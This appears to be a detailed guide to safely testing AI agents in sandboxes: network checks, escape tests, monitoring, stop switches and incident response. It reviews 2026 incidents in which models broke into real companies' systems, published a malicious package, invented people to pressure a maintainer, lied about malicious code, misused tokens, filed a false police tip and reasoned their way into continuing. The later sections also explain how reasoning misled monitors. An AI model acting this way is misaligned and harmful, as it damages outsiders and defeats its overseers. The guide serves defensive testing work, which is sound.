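Decoy credentials are fake keys that open nothing real. OpenSkillRisk puts them in imitation home folders, alongside settings and temporary files, and formats each one like a real key. The refund agent cannot read such folders, but the team could hide a fake administrator's key in an order's delivery notes and see whether the agent sends it to a customer who asks for "everything on file". If each run has a different key, the team can tell which run a leaked key came from.

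The team also has to decide whether a simulated service should accept the decoy key. If the service rejects it, the team still learns that the agent tried to use a key without permission. If the service accepts it, the team also sees what the agent would do with the extra power, but the service must then support administrators' actions. In either case, the team should create the decoy from scratch, since an old key believed to be cancelled may still work.

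### Time, resets and planted difficulties

Many refund rules depend on dates. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, a scenario written for day 29 will have a different correct answer two days later unless the sandbox has its own clock. The order database, payment stub, mailbox and courier should all read the same simulated time. The team can then move the clock forward to test what happens when a payment is five days late. The machine that runs the harness should keep real time, because its secure connection to the model provider may fail if its clock is wrong.

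Clock times also complicate scoring. Liu and colleagues found that times generated during a call could make an otherwise correct prediction fail an exact comparison. The shop's designers should either fix the simulated time at each step or leave such fields out of the comparison. The comparison should still include dates that the rules depend on, such as the delivery date.

Each run needs to start with the simulated world in the same state. A new container is not enough if all runs share one order database, because an agent that refunds a kettle in one run changes the correct answer for the next. The team can save a copy of the database, load it before every run, and confirm that it matches the original.

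A customer played by a model may say different things in each run, even when the data is reset. *T1-Bench* (2026) therefore keeps its data and tools fixed so that only the conversation varies. To reproduce one failure exactly, the shop can replay the customer's saved messages, but these may stop making sense once the agent says something new. Singh and colleagues list random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, among the records a sandbox should keep. The shop needs them to regenerate the same invented orders.

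If everything in the simulated shop worked, the team would learn little about how the agent copes when something goes wrong. Shi and colleagues plant faults from a catalogue of nine types. In some, the service completes a request and then times out, as in the kettle example. In others, the format of the data changes, or a task that appears to be finished is still running. The faults occur in the same way every time, so a repaired agent faces the same faults as the one that failed.

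The original τ-bench shop and airline are public, so an agent may have memorised the answers. To guard against this, Shi and colleagues renamed both businesses and changed every value in their rules, then updated the databases and expected answers to match. A shop that publishes its refund rules has a similar problem. It could test its agent with a different return period, such as 23 days, to find out whether the agent follows the instructions it is given.

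A team can also check whether its scenarios test the rules by removing the rules from the agent's instructions. When Yao and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its score fell only from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks, but from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks. Common sense was apparently enough for most of the shop tasks. If the refund agent did almost as well without the shop's rules, the team would need cases in which the rules and common sense conflict, such as a sympathetic customer who asks for a refund one day after the deadline.

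Difficult cases need harmless counterparts, or an agent could score well by refusing everything. When OpenSkillRisk required agents to read extra safety instructions in advance, the agents took fewer unsafe actions but also reacted too cautiously to an average of 22.5% of 40 harmless packages. For each forged receipt, the refund agent should therefore also receive a genuine one that looks suspicious.

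Finally, the team has to confirm that the scenarios it marked as solvable can be solved. OpenSkillRisk checks that every task can be finished safely, and Shi and colleagues check that every fact an agent needs appears somewhere in the material. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task at least 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes, but they still missed some errors. Of the 40 failures in a sample of 115 runs, four were caused by a typing error or ambiguity in the customer's description. Sierra was still correcting wrong expected answers in 2026, many of which outside users, including Amazon, had found. When the refund agent fails a new scenario, the team should reread the scenario before changing the agent.

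## Checking, running and stopping a test

The shop now has a sandbox, a simulated world and a set of scenarios. Before each batch of runs, the team should check the sandbox itself rather than rely on the design documents, because several of the 2026 incidents began when a test environment differed from what its operators believed.

### Before the run

The team should start the sandbox with the exact settings it will use in the test, then try to connect to systems outside it. A small server at an address the team owns makes a good target, because the attempts disturb nobody and the server's log shows whether one arrived. From each container, the team tries to reach that server by domain name and by IP address, then tries the host computer, the cloud provider's internal services and the containers of a neighbouring run. All of these attempts should fail, and so should a DNS lookup on its own,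 since lookups can carry data past a filter that blocks web traffic. The harness machine should be able to reach only the model provider and the simulated shop. The team then repeats the attempts through the refund agent's five tools, whose code runs in the harness.

Anthropic asks its testing partners to verify the sandbox configuration before every evaluation. When it searched transcripts of its own recent evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

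*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a firm that hosts security tests for AI developers, recommends checking fictional names again before each run, because people constantly register new domains and an invented one may have become real since the last check. The shop can do this by running its scan for unlisted domains and telephone numbers over the invented orders as well.

The next step is to test the boundary. Anthropic wants the model under test to read the sandbox's configuration, look for weaknesses and then try to escape. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely and the internet is off. Ideally the test runs inside a second sandbox, which contains the model if it breaks out of the first. The outer sandbox should keep its own record, because a model that escaped without reporting it would otherwise look like one that had failed to escape.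 Anthropic also advises testing at length. A weakness that the model finds in one attempt in 500 has a 4% chance of appearing in 20 attempts and an 86% chance in 1,000.

A developer can check the refund agent's tools by sending them inputs they should reject, such as an order number containing a database command or an email with an outside address in the CC field. Ordering the agent to escape would reveal little, because it has no shell.

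The team also has to confirm that its tasks are currently solvable, since a scenario that worked last week may now be impossible because a container failed to start. For the refund agent, a short program can perform the correct actions in each scenario, such as looking up the kettle order, refunding $60 and emailing the customer. The program should receive full marks. A model's success in an earlier run is weaker evidence, because the model may not have used the intended route. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it is now adding checks that tasks are solvable by the intended route.

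When an outside firm hosts the test, the client cannot see most of this. According to TechRadar, the machines in Anthropic's incidents were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. The two firms should therefore agree in writing on who checks the network, who can stop the test, and who tells outsiders if something goes wrong. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists the usual terms of a security test, including targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions and the retention of evidence. It also raises the question of whether an evaluator that discovers a configuration error three months later could tell which clients' runs were affected. To do so, the evaluator needs a record of each run's version, configuration and approver. Such records would narrow a search like Anthropic's, which covered more than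 141,000 runs and found three cases.

Irregular adds that firms should agree in advance how they will share transcripts and other forensic evidence. The contract should also reserve time for the checks. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves thousands of simulations or more.

### Telling the model its limits

Anthropic has a rule that prompts in cyber tests must state limits as instructions. The rule covers the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. The table shows how a claim about the environment can be rewritten as an instruction.

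| Part of the scope | Claim, which may be false | Instruction, which applies either way |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | "Every machine you can see is simulated" | "Attack only the three machines listed below" |
| Actions | "No real people are involved" | "Do not contact anyone or create outside accounts" |
| Network | "You do not have internet access" | "Do not access the internet; if you find that you can, stop and report it" |

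The prompt's wording matters most when the boundary has failed. If the prompt says there is no internet access but a website loads, the model could conclude that the prompt is wrong or that the website is part of the simulation. The second conclusion lets it continue with the task. Anthropic suspects that its models interpreted signs of the real internet this way so that they could go on believing in the simulation. An instruction not to use the internet applies whether or not there is a connection.

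Leaving out a limit can also cause problems. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access), nor had it restricted their use of the open internet. It says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

There is little evidence for the wording itself. When Anthropic published its advice, it was still rerunning models with targeted changes to the environment to find out why they had acted as they did. So the advice rests on a plausible reading of a few incidents. It is still worth adopting because it takes almost no effort to follow.

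A prompt cannot replace the sandbox boundary, however it is worded. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance in which specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) also cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

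The written scope is useful to the monitor as well as the model. Anthropic wants the monitor to receive the scope so that it can recognise a violation. The shop can therefore keep the refund agent's release instructions unchanged and give the test's extra limits, such as the list of permitted addresses, only to the monitor.

### Watching the run

Anthropic asks partners to monitor the model's written reasoning, its actions and its network activity continuously. Each source reveals different problems. The table also includes logs from the services the agent uses.

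| What the monitor reads | What it can catch | What it can miss | Example with the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A forbidden action before the harness carries it out | Effects that a permitted call sets off later | An email to an address that is not on the list |
| Network traffic | Any unexpected connection, whichever program opened it | Misuse of a permitted connection | A container that tries to reach the internet |
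| Written reasoning | A plan before any action; a belief that the target is fake | Intentions that the model does not write down | A plan to split a refund to get around the limit |
| Logs of the receiving service | Use of an account or key, as the service saw it | Attempts that never reached the service | A refund in the ledger with no matching tool call |

In AISI's July incident, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. By then the agents' unsanctioned activity had gone on for up to three days. AISI says that dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

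A model's written reasoning can give the earliest warning of a problem, but it is also the easiest source of evidence to make unreliable. Anthropic tries not to train models on their reasoning, because this could teach them to hide it, yet it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. A test team should therefore use reasoning to find problems and never treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that an action was harmless.

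The American agencies list the model, harness, host and network as the layers to monitor, according to the National Law Review. The security executive writing in TechRadar objects that the list omits accounts and access tokens, the layer through which a live agent acts. He adds that a receiving system's log is evidence the agent did not write. His objection applies to the refund agent, because the payment stub's ledger can expose a gap in the harness's records.

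The agencies advise operators to assume that a model's output may contain exploits aimed at the monitor. If the shop uses a language model as a monitor, a hostile email meant for the refund agent may mislead both. Persuasive text can't mislead a simple rule that compares addresses with a list, so the shop should use such rules wherever it can. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys that an agent could touch only after leaving its permitted area. The shop can keep the outside server from the network check as a canary.

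### Blocking, alerting and false alarms

A monitor can alert someone to an action or block it. Anthropic's classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious ones, does both. When it detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human.

Blocking prevents harm, but a mistaken block ruins a run. Blocking also tends to remove the runs in which the agent did something unusual, which the team may most need to see. This is another reason for the shop to block only actions that would cross the boundary. The team should count a blocked run as a separate result, because leaving it out would make the agent look better behaved than it was.

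False alarms are a serious problem when real incidents are rare. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Suppose the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, and a monitor catches 99% of incidents but also flags 1% of harmless runs. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

P(incident | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

If a monitor flagged 1% of harmless runs and one run in 10,000 contained a real incident, the team would get about 100 false alarms for each real incident. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, just over half of a 48-hour evaluation. If the monitor flagged only 1 harmless run in 10,000, about half of its alarms would be real.

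Such a low rate is hard to reach in cyber tests because the permitted work looks like an attack. Irregular reports that existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag most of a model's legitimate offensive actions. Rules about which addresses a model may contact help, since it can attack its assigned target aggressively without contacting an unlisted address. Reading only the start of each transcript doesn't help much, because Irregular's incidents usually came late, often after hundreds of turns.

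Help Net Security's specialists recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on a live agent's normal behaviour before tuning its alarms, but the agent is exposed to real risks during that month. In a sandbox, the shop can collect a first sample of normal behaviour from its 1,000 scripted requests in about two hours. It should then plant some violations and confirm that the alarms go off.

### Stopping a run

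Anyone watching a test, including service staff and outside testers, should be able to stop it without asking permission. Restarting it should require approval from whoever authorised the test. An unnecessary stop wastes some computer time, but a tester who has to find a manager first may lose the only chance to prevent harm.

AISI ended all its evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. That is quick for people, but with 16 sandboxes working at once and two minutes per run, the refund agent would complete another 480 runs in an hour. Software should therefore end any run that breaks a boundary rule, and people can decide whether to stop the rest.

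Stopping the agent may leave some of its work in progress. The Gulf News opinion piece *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to check whether it is pending or complete. The article also cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that emergency controls may need to cut network access and the links between agents and the computers running their models.

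For the refund agent, the stop switch should make the harness refuse further calls, revoke the model key and close the firewall. It should then freeze the machines without deleting them. The team still has to check the payment stub's ledger and the simulated mailbox for requests that were under way when the test was stopped.

An untested stop switch may not work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop and then checks that it has no access left and is doing nothing. The article calls for drills with agents that work as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they can do together. The shop's agents work separately, so the shop can start a full load of 16 runs, plant a forbidden call, press the switch and measure the time until the last entry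 in any log.

### After an alarm

The team should preserve the evidence before it repairs anything. A sandbox that deletes its containers after each run will also delete the traces of an incident, so an alarm should suspend automatic clean-up. Rerunning the test is a poor substitute for those traces. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop noted that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions.

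The National Law Review's summary of the American practices lists what to keep, including model weights, the environment, network logs, and the actions and tool calls that the controls rejected. The shop does not have its provider's model weights, but it can record the exact model version and ask the provider to preserve it. The agencies also recommend having humans verify key facts and using models from a different family to cross-check them. The law firm that wrote the summary warns that keeping so much may conflict with privacy duties, and advises organisations to resolve this before an incident.

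Next, the team has to find out who was affected and tell them. The agencies would include third parties whose systems an agent used on the way to its target. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. Waiting for complaints is not enough. SC Media reports that two of the organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity until somebody told them. Notices can also come late; according to TechRadar, OpenAI informed Australia 84 days after a breach.

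If a test email from the refund agent reaches a real customer, the shop should write to her the same day, explain that the message came from a test, and say whether it will honour any promise the email contained. The shop should also publish an address where outsiders can report strange messages, as the agencies recommend.

Operators should close the hole that the agent used. The agencies also recommend revoking every credential it accessed, rebuilding the affected environment from a verified copy, and checking similar agents for the same failure. Before restarting, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, allowlists, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work, and that the new controls would have caught the incident. They can test the new controls by replaying the agent's recorded tool calls in the repaired sandbox, since the model may act differently if it is run again. They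 should also try variations, because a filter that blocks one address may let a similar one through. Finally, someone should record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

A team can restart in stages. After its pause, Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trying tasks for rewards, but kept some high-risk environments closed until people could review them.

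### Four sets of guidance

AISI's guidance consists of changes to its own practice, which it announced in August. On October 1 it published an update on recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. By October 12 it had resumed testing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

| Guidance | Whom it covers | Force | Network access | Particular emphasis |
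|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's practices for partners, August 2026 | Organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards | A commitment that Anthropic asks of partners | No internet by default; the only outside connection is to the model | Supervised escape tests; wording of scope |
| AISI's changes, August to October 2026 | AISI's own evaluations | Its own policy | Internet access needs a justification; finer controls | Live monitoring; better task design |
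| NIST, NSA and CISA's ten practices, October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents; possibly those that deploy them | Voluntary | A strict allowlist where possible, through a monitored gateway | Evidence, restart and reporting |
| *Securing AI testing environments*, November 2026 | Organisations that test AI for cyber skills or cyber defence | Advice | Limited permissions, after studying how agents could misuse the network | Short-lived credentials; tested shutdown procedures |

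The American document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because a recent executive order requires it, as ExecutiveGov explains. The term does not mean that the agents are more intelligent than people.

All four documents call for monitoring and for limits on what an agent can reach, and none relies on the model to contain itself. They differ in how much of the process they cover. Anthropic's practices for partners focus on preparing a test and ending a bad run, while the American practices also cover recovery and public reporting. The Australian publication excludes live systems, but the American practices may apply to them.

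There is also some disagreement about whether tests should include internet access. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate the danger. Anthropic and AISI allow such tests but now require a specific reason or extra safeguards. Their position seems right for most tests, since a team can add a connection later if the first results show that the test needs one.

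The evidence is strongest for restricting the network. In the incidents that Anthropic and AISI reported, agents reached outsiders through open internet access, and a working block would have stopped them. A block would not stop everything, because OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. The main support for live monitoring is AISI's late discovery, which shows that checking afterwards is too slow but not how well a live monitor would work. The evidence for giving agents solvable tasks is moderate, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. The case for shutdown drills rests mostly on common sense, although a drill does show whether that particular switch works.

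None of the four documents is a law, but voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. According to the National Law Review, the American practices will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. The British government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, but has not settled many of the details.

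### A checklist for the refund agent

An organization that tests a commercial model with its normal safeguards can use the measures in the middle column. A frontier laboratory, which tests the most capable models and sometimes removes their safeguards, also needs the measures in the right column.

| Step | The shop | A frontier laboratory also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Check the network | Try to reach the team's own outside server from every container and tool before each batch | A check of every outside host's environment |
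| Test the boundary | Send bad inputs to the five tools | Long escape attempts by the tested model, in a second sandbox and under supervision |
| Check the tasks | Run a program that solves every scenario | Confirmation that every target is online and the intended route works |
| Assign responsibility | Name one person for the test; sign a contract if another firm hosts it | Written assumptions for each challenge; a configuration record for every run |
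| State the scope | Keep the release instructions; give the test limits to the monitor | Targets, actions and network limits as instructions in every prompt |
| Watch | Use rules for addresses, keys and sums; have staff read some full transcripts | Live monitoring of reasoning, actions and network; attacks on the monitors |
| Stop | End a run automatically; let anyone stop the batch; time one drill | Staff on call throughout; drills with groups of agents |
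| Preserve | Freeze the machines; save the logs and the model version | Model weights, training checkpoints and rejected actions |
| Notify | Tell affected customers, companies and the model provider; make any report the law requires | Reports to government agencies and the public; timelines and transcripts for affected parties |
| Restart | Rebuild, replay the incident and get the original approver's signature | Approval from senior leadership; independent review |

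## How tests have reached real people and systems

Most of the precautions on this checklist respond to tests in 2026 that affected people and companies outside the sandbox. In the most serious cases, the agent was working on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, that the tester has hidden there. The models' usual filters were off, so only the sandbox and the models' own restraint protected outsiders.

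### An environment that was online by mistake

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents across six runs, all in an environment that Irregular had built.

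The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models could attack, so an agent that failed to find the flag could keep looking elsewhere. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which gave it plenty of time to do so.

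In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its simulated target, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It broke in, took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account.

During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to get its simulated target to install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to get into the firm's live database.

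The third incident began when the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while an internal research model was still attacking it. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's system. The model stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its target by giving it an address that another machine was using. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed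 signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

No one detected these attacks while they were happening, and the January one went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic says that checking every network path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner, and that both companies could have read the transcripts more thoroughly.

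In July 2026, Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's transparency (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Irregular later published the recommendations and incident rate discussed in the previous section.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular also found a case in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore met almost the same fault through one supplier. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* also mentions an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark. Several such reports may have a single cause, so it helps to check who built each environment before comparing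 them.

### An environment that was online on purpose

AISI's July incident had a different origin. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, in 122 runs across seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools and because a real attacker would have it.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%).

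In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, substituted a new version of the attack, and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

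One agent also left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and followed the instructions. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but they could still share messages and accounts over the open internet. Using a fresh machine for each run does not make the runs independent if the agents can all write to the same website.

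AISI blames the difficulty of the task and the agent's persistence, as well as the faulty prompts, missing instructions and lack of live monitoring described in earlier sections.

AISI cautions that it observed only a few events, under very specific conditions and without the filters that ordinary users cannot disable. It cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and in August it was still uncertain when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

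### Ordinary tasks on live websites

Tests of everyday skills have reached outsiders too, not just capture-the-flag challenges, which require an attack. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a report that Anthropic published after reviewing more of its transcripts. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, was told to perform example tasks on random web pages. It came across a police form for information about an unsolved killing and submitted an invented tip. The tip went undetected for 72 days. The Philadelphia police had flagged it as spam, so no investigator spent time on it.

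Mythos 5 reached government systems during two similarly ordinary tasks. When Anthropic asked it to identify the place in a photograph, it found access tokens for a government property map and used them to query the map's server directly. For a statistics task, it obtained a token from a state agency's website to download data without paying the agency's fee.

These cases are the most like the refund agent's, because nobody had asked the models to attack anything and the false tip required no hacking. The testers had treated live websites as read-only, but many pages also accept messages. If the shop connected its agent to a courier's real tracking page, the agent might fill in the complaint form there. Anthropic has since stopped running some of these tests, moved others offline, and restricted what its models can do with their web tools.

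### Why six in 141,006 is not a rate

Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.0043%, and AISI's 8.2% is roughly 1,900 times higher. Comparing the two figures shows why neither is the rate at which these models misbehave.

The first problem is that the number of runs that could have led to an attack is unknown. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because a model could have obtained internet access in them, but not every run necessarily had an open connection. Many of the agents may also have found the flag and had no reason to look further. If only 60 runs gave the agent both an open connection and a reason to use it, six incidents would mean that one in ten such runs ended in an attack. If there were 6,000 such runs, the rate would be one in a thousand.

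The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted six runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. AISI counted attempts, the most serious of which failed. A failed attack on a real company might therefore appear in AISI's total but not in Anthropic's.

A search can also miss incidents, as the first search did. The fourth incident came from transcripts outside the original 141,006, so a rate of seven in 141,006 would also be wrong.

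The runs were also not independent, so they provide less evidence than ten separate runs would. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same challenge and the same real company. In one of those four, the model found accounts that other copies of Claude had probably left behind. Some of AISI's agents followed instructions from earlier agents.

A rate is meaningful only if it covers one model, one kind of task and one definition of misbehaviour. Anthropic came closer to measuring such a rate with a simulated challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are useful for comparing the models, but they probably overstate how often the behaviour would occur in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke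 it.

### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. On September 9, it published a detailed assessment of the first three incidents and a shorter one of the fourth, and withdrew much of that explanation. It now says it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

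The researchers read each model's reasoning, then paused the transcripts at various points to question the model. They also replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence to see whether the model would act differently. They found both biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

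Both were worst in Mythos 5. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation. In its reasoning, it described new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. But when the researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, those copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems.

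The model's statements about its situation had little influence on its actions. In replays from the moment when it chose to publish the package, researchers gave it stronger evidence that the network was real. It then said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. It gave up the original route only when the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

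The internal research model spent much longer testing whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that this model eventually stopped by itself. But in replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been luck.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it had permission to attack. It seems to have assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Showing it that the company had existed for years made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

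The early version of Opus 4.6 treated the outsiders' machines as part of the exercise and did not question whether it had permission. It never called its surroundings simulated.

All this evidence has weaknesses. The models' answers changed with the wording of the questions, other AI models did much of the scoring, and the replays began after a model had already started to misbehave. Still, the results can help testers write prompts. Making it obvious that a system was real would not have been enough to stop Opus 4.7. A prompt that states which systems are in scope addresses both mistakes, because a model that follows it will leave other systems alone whether it believes they are simulated or thinks their owners have agreed.

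A statement of scope can become less effective as an agent continues working. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the researchers inserted a reminder immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when they inserted it three turns earlier. They did not measure how a clear instruction at the start would have affected the whole run, but testers should not expect one sentence to control an agent for 34 hours.

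### A faulty environment or a badly behaved model

There is a good case for blaming the test environments. The prompts gave the models false information, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and some of the targets were unreachable. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit and couldn't. When the researchers replayed the third incident with a working command for giving up, the internal model used it in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. In July, it called the first three "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models.

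The environment does not fully explain the attack, because other models behaved differently in it. Kumari reports that in replays of AISI's incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. They saw similar results in other developers' models, though Mythos 5 was particularly bad.

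Anthropic now considers its choice between two versions of Mythos 5 a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. One had been trained on impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other because employees found it much more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, sees the behaviour as part of a wider pattern. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), he calls it "genie-like", because the agent does what the user asked in a way the user did not expect. The article gives the example of an Australian's agent that reportedly hacked a gym's booking system and removed someone else's reservation to get its user into a class. If that account is accurate, badly designed tests are not the only problem.

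Anthropic holds both views, and they are compatible because the harm required both the environment and the model to fail. Either a sealed environment or a model that stopped at the first sign of a real system would have prevented most or all of it. Anthropic's July position was more comfortable for a model developer, so its later revision is more credible.

A tester usually cannot retrain the model, so the sandbox has to work even if the model behaves badly. AISI (2026) now says that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. But the tester should not dismiss an attack as an accident of the set-up when reporting the results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning contains a statement that everything is simulated.

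Anthropic and AISI still disagree about why newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the possible explanations are improved training and awareness of being tested, which the next section discusses.

### Independent reviews

Both organisations turned to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks. AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR review its case but was still working out the scope. METR does not appear to have published findings on either case.

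On October 23, Anthropic and AISI each published a report analysing AISI's incident, and both concluded that Mythos 5 behaved badly. These reports are the closest thing to an outside check so far, but neither organisation is neutral, since Anthropic made the model and AISI ran the test.

METR runs its own evaluations and could have the same problems. METR (2026) said on August 31 that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its tests. Anthropic's first scan missed an incident, so METR's result is also provisional.

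### Causes and controls

The table matches each cause with the control that was missing and with a similar risk for the refund agent.

| Cause | What happened | Missing control | Similar risk for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the network | Prompts said there was no internet access, but the machines were online | A network check before each batch; scope written as an instruction | A tool's code contacts the real payment company from the harness |
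| Deliberate openness | AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools | A short allowlist, or tools installed beforehand; a new decision for each model | A developer connects the courier's live website to make the test realistic |
| Unsolvable task | Targets became unreachable, and one agent could not quit | A solvability check; an automatic end when the target fails; a working way to give up | The order database crashes and the tool for passing cases to staff is also broken |
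| Name shared with a real target | Opus 4.7 attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Domains that the tester owns; a list of permitted addresses | An invented customer has a real person's email address |
| Late detection | AISI needed three days, and Anthropic about seven months in one case | A live monitor that can block actions | Emails leave the sandbox, and the shop learns of them from complaints |
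| Shared supplier | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had unintended internet access at Irregular | Each client's own check; a contract that requires the supplier to warn every client | The firm that hosts the shop's tests repairs a fault for another client only |

Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written down the harm it was causing. The shop could check each transcript twice, once with the refund agent's reasoning and once without it, and have a person look at any run that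 either check flags.

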